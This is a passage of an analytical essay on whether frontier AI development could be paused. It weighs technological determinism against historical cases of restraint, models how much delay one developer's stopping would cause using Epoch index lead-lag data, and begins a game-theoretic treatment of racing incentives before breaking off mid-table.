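*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the appeal to competition in the AI debate to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer. In 1983 Vinge declared that a "singularity", a point at which technology transforms human life beyond recognition, was inevitable. Ten years later, in a paper for NASA, he added that the gains from superhuman AI were so great that people would do anything to be first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later made the more cautious claim that such a transformation is likely if present trends continue and superintelligence proves feasible. The prospects for a pause today depend on whether the advantage from AI is closer to 3 per cent a year or 50. Someone who expects AI to bring decisive military superiority within a few years will expect rivals to exploit a pause almost at once.

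### The constructivist objections

Historians who have closely studied the origins of technologies generally regard them as social products that democracies can control, according to the summary of Merritt Roe Smith's collection *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994). Constructivist scholars support this view with detailed studies of how particular designs won. In 1984 Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker described the bicycle of the late nineteenth century. Athletic young men liked the high-wheeled model because it was fast and daring, while many women and older riders thought it dangerous. Some people considered air-filled tyres an ugly cure for vibration until racers found that they were faster. Several groups wanted different things from a bicycle, and the design that lasted depended on which of them manufacturers managed to satisfy, even though the low-wheeled bicycle with air tyres now looks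 like the obvious end of a single line of progress.

Donald MacKenzie made a similar argument about nuclear missiles in 1990. He interviewed the engineers who designed the guidance systems and found that steady improvements in accuracy depended on particular officers and laboratories who wanted accurate missiles and fought for the money to build them, even though the improvement seemed automatic from outside. Makers of navigation systems for airliners prioritized reliability and cost because their customers cared more about those. If AI is similar, its capabilities are rising steadily because many people are paying for that, and they might pay for something else.

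Others object to the language. The historian Leo Marx, quoted in *Shells and peripherals*, wrote that "Technology, as such, makes nothing happen". He thought that treating technology as an agent relieves citizens of difficult decisions. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, finds this language in two essays from 2024, Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Both men present AGI as the next stage in a historical progression, although their companies compete and have reasons to sound different. Barkett argues that such essays leave out the alternatives, such as a different pace or different institutions in charge. Two essays are a small sample, and Barkett's method, like Leach's, cannot show whether AGI is inevitable.

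Dafoe replies to the constructivists that both sides can be right at different scales. Someone who follows one device through a few years of meetings and prototypes will see choices everywhere, but most of the choices cancel out in a comparison of whole societies over several centuries, because competition has removed the societies that chose badly. He also points out that "technological determinism" is mostly an insult that critics apply to others, so few scholars look for the conditions under which it might be true.

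This is a reasonable settlement, but it gives little support to Amodei's January argument, which concerns a handful of companies over months or years. The evidence for choice is strongest at that scale. Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, has argued in an essay that the future of AI is "already written" and that attempts to steer it will only delay the inevitable. In his reply, *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago argues that people can still choose which technologies to develop first. Mechanize's claim also implies that delay is possible, which is what many advocates of a slowdown want.

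### Searching for technologies that people left alone

Strong determinism would be hard to defend if people often gave up useful technologies. Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, has been collecting cases in which people delayed a technology, never built it, or abandoned it after development. In comments on an internet forum, he put the total at about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed much more investigation. He rates each case on how strong the restraint was and how well the case transfers to AGI, and he describes these ratings as subjective.

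In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for Verfassungsblog, Maas groups some of the cases by cause. In some, the delay was not a deliberate choice to hold back. People had been weaving for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733, and English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Other cases involved a decision not to proceed. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early version of the internet, and the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never carried out. In the early 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended a ten-year AI programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more applied computing.

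The investors' mistake about the sawmills counts against the idea that people promptly build whatever would be profitable, but it doesn't show that anyone could deliberately stop AI. The committee's decision about the Soviet network shows that a state can end its own project, which few people doubt.

Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) lists economically valuable technologies that people have pursued far more slowly than they could have because of concerns about safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food, geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) and much medical research. American regulators, she writes, banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Genetic modification of humans is the hardest example for an adaptationist to explain. She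 observes that countries barely pursue it, even though it would make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to avoid it. Grace says she is guessing at the economic value of these technologies, and she did not sample them systematically.

AI Impacts, the group for which Grace was writing, later adopted a stricter definition. In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, a case counts if an actor could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect that actor. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and reading, then choose a promising one and answer a standard set of questions about it. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases they have investigated.

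| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value forgone | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Global organisations and large countries | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups oppose the experiments that would have to come first |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Political decisions, local opposition that grew into national movements, and accidents |
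| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives in the COVID-19 pandemic | Boards take the blame for harm but get little credit for benefits |

Rick Korzekwa drew lessons from these cases in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023). He thinks social norms account for much of the restraint, especially when regulators enforce them. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of the rules would lose its standing in medicine and might not survive. He also found that limits on using a technology slow its improvement. The cost of nuclear plants fell as countries built more of them, until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition began to reduce construction and engineers had fewer chances to learn.

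The geoengineering case also shows how one person can end a period of restraint. Climate scientists treated research on cooling the planet as taboo until the editor of a major climate journal broke with that convention in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers on the subject had risen more than twentyfold.

Korzekwa mainly doubts whether anyone was really tempted. Society might gain trillions of dollars from a technology while no company or government could collect much of it. Pfizer, for instance, might have earned little extra by having its COVID-19 vaccine ready two months earlier. If so, these cases are weaker evidence of what would happen when a single developer expects to collect the profits.

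### Biological weapons

In November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ended the American programme to develop them. His advisers had concluded that such weapons added little to the strength of a country with nuclear arms, and that American research might show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The army destroyed its stocks over the next few years. In 1972 the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed a convention banning the development, production and possession of biological weapons.

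The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its own biological weapons programme. It set up Biopreparat, ostensibly a civilian business, and the wider programme came to employ tens of thousands of people, some of whom used new genetic techniques to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. President Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged the programme in 1992, and American officials still accuse Russia of maintaining an offensive programme.

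Nixon could stop the American programme but not the Soviet one, so the claim "if we stop, others will continue" was true in this case. He contributed to a treaty, but it had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union, a major signatory, broke it. Korzekwa calls the Soviet research the best example he knows of a government secretly doing what most people consider unethical.

The prediction that whoever abstains from a technology will suffer for it fared worse. The United States had no biological weapons for the last two decades of the Cold War and came to no obvious harm. An adaptationist can answer that the weapons were never of much military use, but the Soviet leaders who funded them evidently disagreed. If we judge whether a technology was useful by whether everyone kept it, no case could count against the theory.

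### Supersonic airliners

In 1963, President Kennedy committed the United States to building a supersonic airliner. Boeing won the contract to design it, and the government paid most of the cost. By the end of the decade, critics were objecting to the project's expense, noise and possible effects on the atmosphere. In March 1971 Congress cut off the money, with the Senate voting 51 to 46, and Boeing abandoned the aircraft before finishing a prototype.

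The competing Soviet and British-French projects continued. The Tu-144 had first flown at the end of 1968 and Concorde a few months later. Britain had tried to leave the Concorde project in 1964, but its treaty with France had no provision for withdrawal. Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, and the Tu-144 in 1977.

Neither aircraft led to the widespread supersonic travel that its makers had expected. The Tu-144 carried passengers for about seven months. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, all with British Airways and Air France. The last retired in 2003, and no airline has flown passengers at supersonic speed since.

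The American cancellation did not stop Concorde, but Americans did more damage to it as customers and regulators. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy it in January 1973, and a few months later the US government banned civil supersonic flight over land, closing off routes across a huge market. An actor may therefore have little influence over a technology when it stops building it, but much more when it refuses to buy it or let others use it. Poor economics also hurt Concorde. It burned a great deal of fuel to carry about a hundred people, so competitors could leave it the market without losing out.

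### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and infect people. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, as well as experiments that would insert genes from animal viruses.

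As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments and a ban on the most dangerous. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these principles into guidelines for the research it funded, then relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen. Bacteria were making human insulin by 1978, and it went on sale in 1982.

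In this case everyone stopped for about seven months, and then the technology advanced with new safeguards. Berg's group had influence but not control, because it could not compel anyone to stop. It helped that the field was small, that its leading researchers had signed the letter, and that most laboratories depended on public money. The pause also had a clear purpose and a meeting at which it could end. The episode does not show that the same people could have stopped the work for ten years, particularly once companies began to sell the results.

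### Nuclear weapons

At a press conference in March 1963, Kennedy said he feared that by 1970 there might be ten nuclear powers instead of four, and by 1975 fifteen or twenty. By 1975 there were six or seven: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, almost certainly Israel, and India, which had tested a device the year before. Today there are nine, including Pakistan and North Korea.

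Many of the countries that might have joined them turned back. Sweden gave up its plans in the 1960s, and South Korea and Taiwan stopped theirs under American pressure. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. In his Verfassungsblog essay, Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. Meanwhile, the countries that already had the bomb kept building more, and the world's stock of warheads grew until the mid-1980s, when it reached about 70,000.

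Kennedy's figures were a warning about what might happen "unless we are successful", so the later record does not show that he misjudged the danger. Governments responded to that danger. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. The superpowers protected some allies and threatened to withdraw help from others, and countries that could supply nuclear materials restricted their export.

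So a few powerful states, acting together and separately, greatly limited who had the technology, although they did not try very hard to limit its growth in their own hands. None of them could have limited its spread alone. The closest parallel for AI would be the leading countries keeping advanced systems from everyone else while continuing to improve their own, which would not slow progress at the frontier.

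### What the lists leave out

Maas thinks that lists such as his underestimate how often people hold back, because a technology that nobody built leaves few traces. People remember failures of arms control more readily than cancelled projects, and observers tend to assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked. In a later essay, *No True Scotland*, he borrows an example from the historian Benjamin Breen, who describes wooden towers hundreds of feet high that stood near modern Peshawar in the second century. Lightning eventually burned them down, and almost nothing remains to show how impressive they were.

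The lists have a bias in the other direction too. Their compilers looked for restraint, and nobody has made a matching list of technologies that people tried and failed to stop. We therefore cannot use the 160 cases to estimate how often restraint succeeds. The nuclear programmes are a partial exception, because Maas gives the number of programmes and says that states abandoned most of them. Restraint can also end after a researcher has recorded it. Maas cites the electric car as an example of a delayed technology. Electric cars held as large a share of the American market as petrol cars in the 1900s and then declined, but carmakers now sell millions of them.

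Scholars also dispute which periods of history are relevant. Heilbroner argued in a later essay that technical change was more haphazard before capitalism, when no comparable economic pressure guided it. On that view, we can learn little from Japan's restrictions on firearms about companies that answer to investors. Maas replies in *No True Scotland* that historians still disagree about what caused the industrial revolution, so they have no principled way to decide which earlier societies are irrelevant. He accepts that we can generally learn more from recent cases. The objection does not rule out the four cases above, because all of them come from industrial states in the twentieth century and three involved Cold War rivals.

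### Is AI too profitable and too easy to copy?

Someone who accepts this record may still think AI is different. Maas says that several features that helped people hold back in the past are weaker or missing in AI: a long and uncertain path to any payoff, no profitable products along the way, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. A commenter on the LessWrong post *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* contrasts AI with nuclear power. The commenter argues that policymakers will find it harder to win support for strict rules on AI because a company can train and release a system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later.

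Grace replies that people overestimate economic forces. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial diseases were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. She also argues that if a kind of AI would probably ruin whoever built it, building it would not be profitable, and only people who misjudge the danger would push for it. This second argument is a good reason to think that evidence of danger could change developers' behaviour. It applies less to a developer that expects to make money for years before anything goes wrong.

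In 2023, Korzekwa compared annual funding for AI, then around $100 billion, with the trillions at stake in geoengineering. The comparison is now out of date because investment in AI has risen far above that level. The comparison is also between money that investors had committed and benefits that nobody could easily collect. Korzekwa expected developers to capture the value of AI more easily than anyone could capture the value of geoengineering or nuclear power.

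The objection about copying is weaker than it looks, at least for short pauses. Recombinant DNA techniques were easy to copy and biologists in many countries were learning them, yet the moratorium held. But it lasted only months, and there was nothing to sell. Most countries still do without nuclear weapons despite their enormous value to states, but a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which are difficult to make in secret. None of the four cases combines large private profits, easy copying and restraint that lasted for years. They therefore offer no precedent for AI companies stopping for a decade, though the 1974 moratorium is evidence against the claim that they could not stop for six months.

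Korzekwa expects more of the nuclear precedent to apply to frontier AI if powerful systems need large facilities and equipment that is easy to track. Even then, he says, inspectors may struggle to tell a data centre that is training an AI model from one that is updating a search engine, whereas a half-built reactor is easy to recognise. He adds that the standard of success for nuclear power might not be good enough for AI. Building half as many power stations roughly halves the danger, but a single AI system might be enough to endanger everyone.

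## Replaceability: slowing one developer and slowing the frontier

When Congress stopped paying for Boeing's supersonic airliner, Britain and France carried on with Concorde. Many people in AI expect something similar if their own company stops, and they say, "If we do not build it, someone else will." Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

- At least one other developer has the chips, money, staff and ideas to reach the same capability.
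- That developer would still try to reach it if we stopped.
- It would get there so soon after us that the difference would not matter.
- What it built would be about as safe and as useful as what we would have built.

If all four premises are true, our stopping would change nothing important. In conversation, people usually mention only that others are able and willing to build the capability. Those two premises show only that it would arrive eventually. To conclude that stopping makes no difference, we also need to know how much later it would arrive. Amodei's "nearly as fast" is a claim about that delay, but he gave no number.

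That number is the counterfactual delay, which is how much later a capability arrives if an actor stops than if it continues. Nobody can observe it directly, since only one of the two happens. Two simple models with imaginary developers show what it depends on.

### Model 1: four developers who depend on luck

Suppose four developers are looking for the same breakthrough and learn nothing from one another. Each has a constant rate of success, r, per year. Its chance of success in any short period is r times the length of the period in years, so a developer with a rate of 0.25 has a chance of about 0.25/365 on any given day. Working alone, that developer would take 1/r years on average, or four years. When developers work independently, their rates add up to a total, R, and the average wait until one of them succeeds is 1/R years.

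Let the four rates be 0.25, 0.15, 0.06 and 0.04. They add up to 0.5, so the average wait is two years.

| Who stops | Combined rate of the rest | Average wait | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.50 | 2 years | None |
| The leader | 0.25 | 4 years | 2 years |
| The smallest developer | 0.46 | About 2.17 years | About 2 months |
| The leader, but rivals absorb 80% of its lost rate | 0.45 | About 2.22 years | Just under 3 months |

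The last row depends on replaceability, the degree to which others make up for the work an actor stops doing. Rivals might hire the leader's researchers, rent its chips and win its customers. If a is the share of the leader's rate that they absorb, the delay is 1/(R − (1 − a)r) − 1/R. The leader's departure then causes a two-year delay if a is 0 and no delay if a is 1.

The two-year delay is an average of two cases. The leader supplies half the combined rate, so half the time a rival would have succeeded first anyway and the leader's absence makes no difference. In the other half, a rival succeeds four years later on average. A leader in this position can influence the date but cannot guarantee any delay.

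The delay also depends on how close the breakthrough is. If all four rates were ten times higher, the average wait would be 2.4 months, and losing the leader would add another 2.4 months. So if one person says that losing the leader would double the wait and another says that it would add only a few weeks or months, they may agree about the leader's share of the work and disagree about how close the breakthrough is.

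Constant rates are unrealistic because they imply that a developer with five years of preparation is no more likely to succeed tomorrow than it was on its first day. The model also assumes that the others' work doesn't depend on the leader's. If the others had been learning from the leader, and their rates fell by 40 per cent when it stopped, the average wait would be 6.7 years instead of four. A company that was spending heavily to catch a rival might also spend less once the rival has gone. And all four might fail together for lack of chips, which the model rules out by treating their rates as independent.

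### Model 2: a leader and a follower

Progress at the frontier looks steadier than it would if it depended on one lucky breakthrough. The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that the best models have gained about 15 points a year on this index since April 2024, compared with about 8 a year before that.

Suppose a leader and a follower both gain 15 points a year, and the follower is four months, or 5 points, behind. The leader would need 24 months to reach a level 30 points above its present one. If the leader stops today, the follower has 35 points to gain and needs 28 months, so the capability arrives four months later than it would have. When both move at the same speed, the delay equals the follower's lag (the time it takes to match a capability that the leader has reached), however distant the target.

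However, the follower may have kept up partly through spillovers, the progress that one developer gains from another's results, models, staff or example. If it would gain only 10 points a year without them, it would need 42 months to gain its 35 points, and the capability would arrive 18 months late. For a target 60 points away, the delay would be 30 months.

In general, let D be the distance to the target, g the leader's speed, L the lag in years and h the follower's speed after the leader stops. The delay in years is (D + gL)/h − D/g. Small changes in h can change the delay considerably. If the follower took over the leader's chips and staff and sped up to 17.5 points a year, it would reach the target exactly when the leader would have. At any higher speed, it would get there sooner than the leader would have.

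A follower would probably not slow down at once, because it could keep copying what the leader had already done until it reached the level at which the leader stopped. Catching up would take four months at the old speed, and the remaining 30 points would take 36 months at the new one. The capability would arrive 16 months late instead of 18.

The model leaves out luck, other followers, changes in the pace of progress and the use of AI to build AI. Amodei said in January that AI was already substantially accelerating Anthropic's work on its next models. If each developer's speed depends on its own best model, this acceleration doesn't change the four-month delay, because the follower goes through it four months after the leader. The delay grows if the follower's engineers had been paying to use the leader's models to write their code, because they would never get the newer, better models they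 were counting on.

### Multiple discovery

Evidence from the history of science bears on both models. Heilbroner gave simultaneous discovery as one of his reasons for thinking that technology follows a fixed order. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the classic collection of such cases by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace). Ogburn and Thomas thought that once a culture had the necessary elements, somebody was likely to combine them.

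The sociologist Robert Merton went further in a 1961 paper, arguing that multiple discovery is the normal case in science. He thought that many discoveries made by one person would also have been made by others if the first publication had not led them to abandon their work. He and Elinor Barber examined 264 multiple discoveries. In only about a fifth of these cases did the discoveries come within a year of each other, while in about a third they were spread over ten years or more. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns arrived at them again 34 years later, in 1900.

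These intervals are an inexact measure of how long each discovery would have been delayed without its first discoverer. Once a result is well known, nobody can discover it independently, so long intervals appear mostly where the first discovery attracted little notice. There were also far fewer scientists then, and news travelled slowly. But the lists do show that even when someone else would make a discovery, it can take them much longer.

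In the late 1970s, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton asked whether chance alone could explain multiples, discoveries that two or more people make independently. If many people try to make a discovery and each has a small chance of success, the number who succeed should follow the Poisson distribution. The probability of exactly k successes is then μ^k e^(−μ)/k!, where μ is the average number. Simonton collected 579 multiples, of which 449 had two discoverers, 104 had three and 18 had four. A μ of about 0.7 reproduces these proportions almost exactly. It also implies that about 50 per cent of possible discoveries have no discoverer, 35 per cent have one and 15 per cent have two or more.

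So we would expect a long list of multiples even if no particular discovery was inevitable. But Simonton counted only the multiples. The numbers of discoveries made by one person or by nobody come from the formula, and they would be wrong if discoveries differ greatly in difficulty.

For AI, μ would probably vary with the kind of advance. Several well-funded companies are trying to train larger models by similar methods, so the average number able to take the next step could be well above one. If μ is 3, the chance that nobody takes it is 5 per cent. Far fewer people may be working on an unusual idea, and losing one of them could delay it by years.

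### When a field loses its leader

Lists of multiples include only discoveries that someone else also made. A better test is to see what others do after a leading contributor is lost for reasons unrelated to the work. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) did this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, using the early deaths of 452 eminent life scientists. Within each scientist's subfields, they compared the work of the scientist's collaborators with that of other researchers.

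Collaborators published far fewer articles in the subfield after the leader's death. Non-collaborators published 8.6 per cent more on average, and many of them had not worked in the subfield before. Their additional articles drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the leader during his or her lifetime. Even after the death, newcomers entered only those subfields where they could expect less hostility to ideas from outside.

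The fall among collaborators resembles the follower's slowdown in Model 2 when spillovers end. *Superstar Extinction* (2010), an earlier paper by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang, found that coauthors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 per cent after a star's death and stayed lower. The rise among outsiders resembles replacement, except that the outsiders took the subfield in new directions. If AI works the same way, the departure of a leading developer might considerably change what others produce, with little effect on how much. That would undermine the premise that a replacement would build much the same thing.

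The two fields clearly differ. A biologist's death frees grants and journal space that a newcomer can use fairly quickly, while a frontier AI developer needs enormous numbers of chips. If an AI company stops, its researchers could join a rival the next week, whereas a dead scientist's knowledge is partly lost. The study is also limited because it counts articles and citations, which do not show whether a particular discovery arrived later than it would have if the star had lived.

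### Who leads in AI, and for how long

The record of which AI model was best at each date gives more direct evidence. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models held the lead, starting with Claude 3 Opus. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and the longest, by OpenAI's o1, was 98 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* presents the change as a sign of much fiercer competition.

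The seven-week median measures how quickly one leading model replaces another, even when both come from the same company. A company that doubled the number of models it released could therefore shorten the median without any rival getting closer. The underlying scores, which Epoch AI published in September 2026, show 17 successions from Claude 3 Opus to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The lead passed to a different company in only nine of them. In the other eight, OpenAI replaced its own model. OpenAI held first place for about 80 per cent of those 27 months.

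The time another company took to match each level is a more useful measure. The table gives this time for several of OpenAI's leading models, using the September scores and counting from the public release of OpenAI's model to the public release of the model that matched it.

| OpenAI model | Released | First model from another company to match its score | Months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 11.6 |
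| o1-mini | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 4.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 3.4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 7.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 1.5 |

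Since late 2024, the lag has mostly been three or four months, close to the figure in Model 2. Individual entries are less reliable than the overall pattern. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.15 points of o3's score, a gap far smaller than the margin of error. If that counts as a match, the lag was under three months instead of seven. Epoch AI also warns that it treats any increase in the estimated score as a change of leader, and that several leads would be longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

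Release dates can also mislead. A company may finish a model months before selling it, or launch it early because a competitor has just announced one. The table measures the lag between products, and the lag between the companies' best unreleased systems could be longer or shorter.

In mid-August 2026, Anthropic led the index with 162.5 points, followed by OpenAI with 161.7, the Chinese company Moonshot AI with 157.3 and Google with 157.1. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, OpenAI was about three weeks behind Anthropic, and Moonshot about four and a half months. The gap between the top two was too small to say with confidence which was ahead.

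The order changed in November, when Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026). *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the Epoch index, higher than the earlier trend predicted. Its lead over the August scores may be smaller than it looks, because Epoch has changed the index's statistical method (Barry, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, 2026).

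Anthropic also leads narrowly on other measures. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 moved past Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a separate index run by the firm Artificial Analysis. But in Anthropic's own results, Carbon leads on one test of automation, by 53.9 per cent to 51.4, so even the order of the top two depends on the task.

If every American company stopped, the relevant lag would be China's. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. In Model 2, a seven-month lag causes a seven-month delay if the Chinese developers keep up their speed. If they slowed from 15 points a year to 10 without American work to learn from, the level 30 points away would arrive about 22 months late.

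### Close rivals or good copyists?

Until the leader stops, the follower in both versions of Model 2 is four months behind and gains 15 points a year. The record of leads and lags would be the same whether the follower could continue alone or depends on the leader, so we cannot use it to tell whether the delay would be four months or 18.

The lead has passed between companies nine times, and Anthropic and Google have each taken it more than once. A developer that only copied the leader would never overtake it, so both evidently add something of their own. But the lead could also change this way among three companies that continually borrow from one another, and in that case the other two would slow down if one left.

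The best test case so far is the reasoning model, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024 with o1-preview and o1-mini. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and OpenAI trained them to do this with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Epoch AI found that the frontier has since advanced by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Google released an experimental reasoning model in December 2024, DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Anthropic released one in February.

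This could be a case of multiple discovery. Researchers at several companies had been thinking along similar lines, and three groups could hardly have produced working systems within five months if they had started from nothing. It could also be spillover. OpenAI hid the models' full reasoning from users, but their release showed everyone that the approach worked and was worth paying for, so rivals no longer had to choose between a dozen uncertain ideas.

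How much the example sped up progress depends on when somebody else would have provided it. If nobody else had, and the slower trend had continued, models would have reached GPT-5's August 2025 level around the middle of 2027. This puts the upper limit on the speedup at nearly two years, which is probably far too high because many people were close to the idea. The estimate may also exaggerate the difference between the trends, because developers shifted effort away from the older kind of model once the new kind was doing well. The true figure could be anything from a few weeks to a year or more, and the public record does not narrow that range much.

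A follower can also learn from a finished model, either by training its own system on the model's answers or by starting from published weights. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Staff also take knowledge with them when they change employers. If the leader stops, its rivals can still use everything it has released, and they may gain its staff. They lose only its future discoveries and the example it would have set, so spillovers would shrink gradually.

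Amodei himself believes in spillovers. In November he wrote that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He calls this a real tension in Anthropic's strategy. It is also in tension with his January argument, because if Anthropic speeds up the field by being ahead, the field would slow down to some extent if Anthropic stopped. He could reply that the effect is small, so others would still arrive nearly as fast. But he says that a company's example has a "very strong" effect on safety, because candidates who choose Anthropic for a responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, which then take an interest in it. He would need to explain why rivals respond so strongly to losing candidates and only weakly to losing customers to a more capable model.

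One could coherently hold that Anthropic is easy to replace as a builder of capable systems but hard to replace as a builder of careful ones. On that view, its departure would bring a short delay and worse safeguards. Amodei's case for founding the company, that it could leave the world safer than if it did not exist, relies on something like this position. But anyone who holds it must give up the fourth premise, that a replacement would build much the same thing.

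The best evidence would come from a leading developer stopping for a year while outsiders tracked whether its rivals kept progressing at the same speed. Pauses so far have been too short to test this. Until there is a longer one, three to four months is a reasonable estimate of how much the frontier would be delayed if a single American leader stopped and its close rivals could continue on their own. If those rivals depend heavily on the leader, a delay of more than a year is quite possible.

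### The moral argument that nobody makes a difference

One can accept the prediction that "someone else will build it" without accepting the moral judgement that "there is nothing wrong with our building it", and vice versa. People often infer the judgement directly from the prediction.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the moral argument in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He imagined 100 armed bandits raiding a village where 100 people each have a bowl of 100 beans to eat. In the first raid, each bandit takes a different villager's whole bowl. In the second, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has noticeably harmed any one of them. Glover thought it absurd to excuse the second raid, and proposed that each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the total harm. He was more willing to accept the excuse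 when someone else really would do all of the same harm instead, provided that side effects, such as the example one sets, are also counted.

Derek Parfit rejected the excuse more broadly in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit held that an act may be wrong, even if it harms nobody by itself, because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. The people responsible are the smallest group who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. In the three-lab example, where any lab can advance the frontier if it has chips, that group is A, B and C. Each is right that the other two would have continued, but on Parfit's principle this doesn't excuse any of them.

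Bernard Williams had raised a different objection in 1973. In his example, George, an unemployed chemist, strongly opposes chemical and biological weapons, and a colleague can get him a job developing them. If George refuses, a more zealous man will take the job and push the research along faster. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their results, will tell George to accept. Williams did not claim that this answer must be wrong, but he thought it left out the important fact that George himself would be making the weapons. Some researchers who join a frontier developer to make it safer are in much the same position.

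Philosophers still disagree about cases in which each contribution seems too small to matter. Shelly Kagan argued in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) that in such cases some act must tip the balance, and that since nobody knows which one, each person should count a small chance of causing a large harm. Julia Nefsky replied the same year that Kagan had not shown that every case contains such a tipping point. Model 1 does contain one. The leader has an even chance of being the developer whose absence would have delayed everyone by another four years on average, and it cannot know in advance whether it is.

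## Racing incentives: why actors who could stop may not

By stopping, a leading developer would probably delay frontier AI by a few months, and a large state or a chip supplier might delay it for longer. Some heads of AI companies say they would like slower progress, yet they keep building. The usual explanation is that they are in a race and would fall behind if they slowed down alone.

Game theorists study such situations with race models. The modeller lists the choices open to each actor and assigns each actor a payoff for every combination of the actors' choices, a number that represents how much the actor wants that result. The modeller then works out which choice serves each actor best. Pausing is always one of the choices, so these models assume that the actor is able to pause. A model can show that pausing alone is against an actor's interest. That would explain why the actor is unwilling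 to stop, but it would not show that the actor is unable to.

### Two games

Suppose developers A and B each choose whether to pause or race without knowing the other's choice. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by pausing and 2 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 2 each, although both would prefer to pause together and get 3. Promising each other to pause doesn't help unless something enforces the promise, because each gains by breaking it.

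Now suppose that both developers think racing is so dangerous that they would rather pause together than race alone.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
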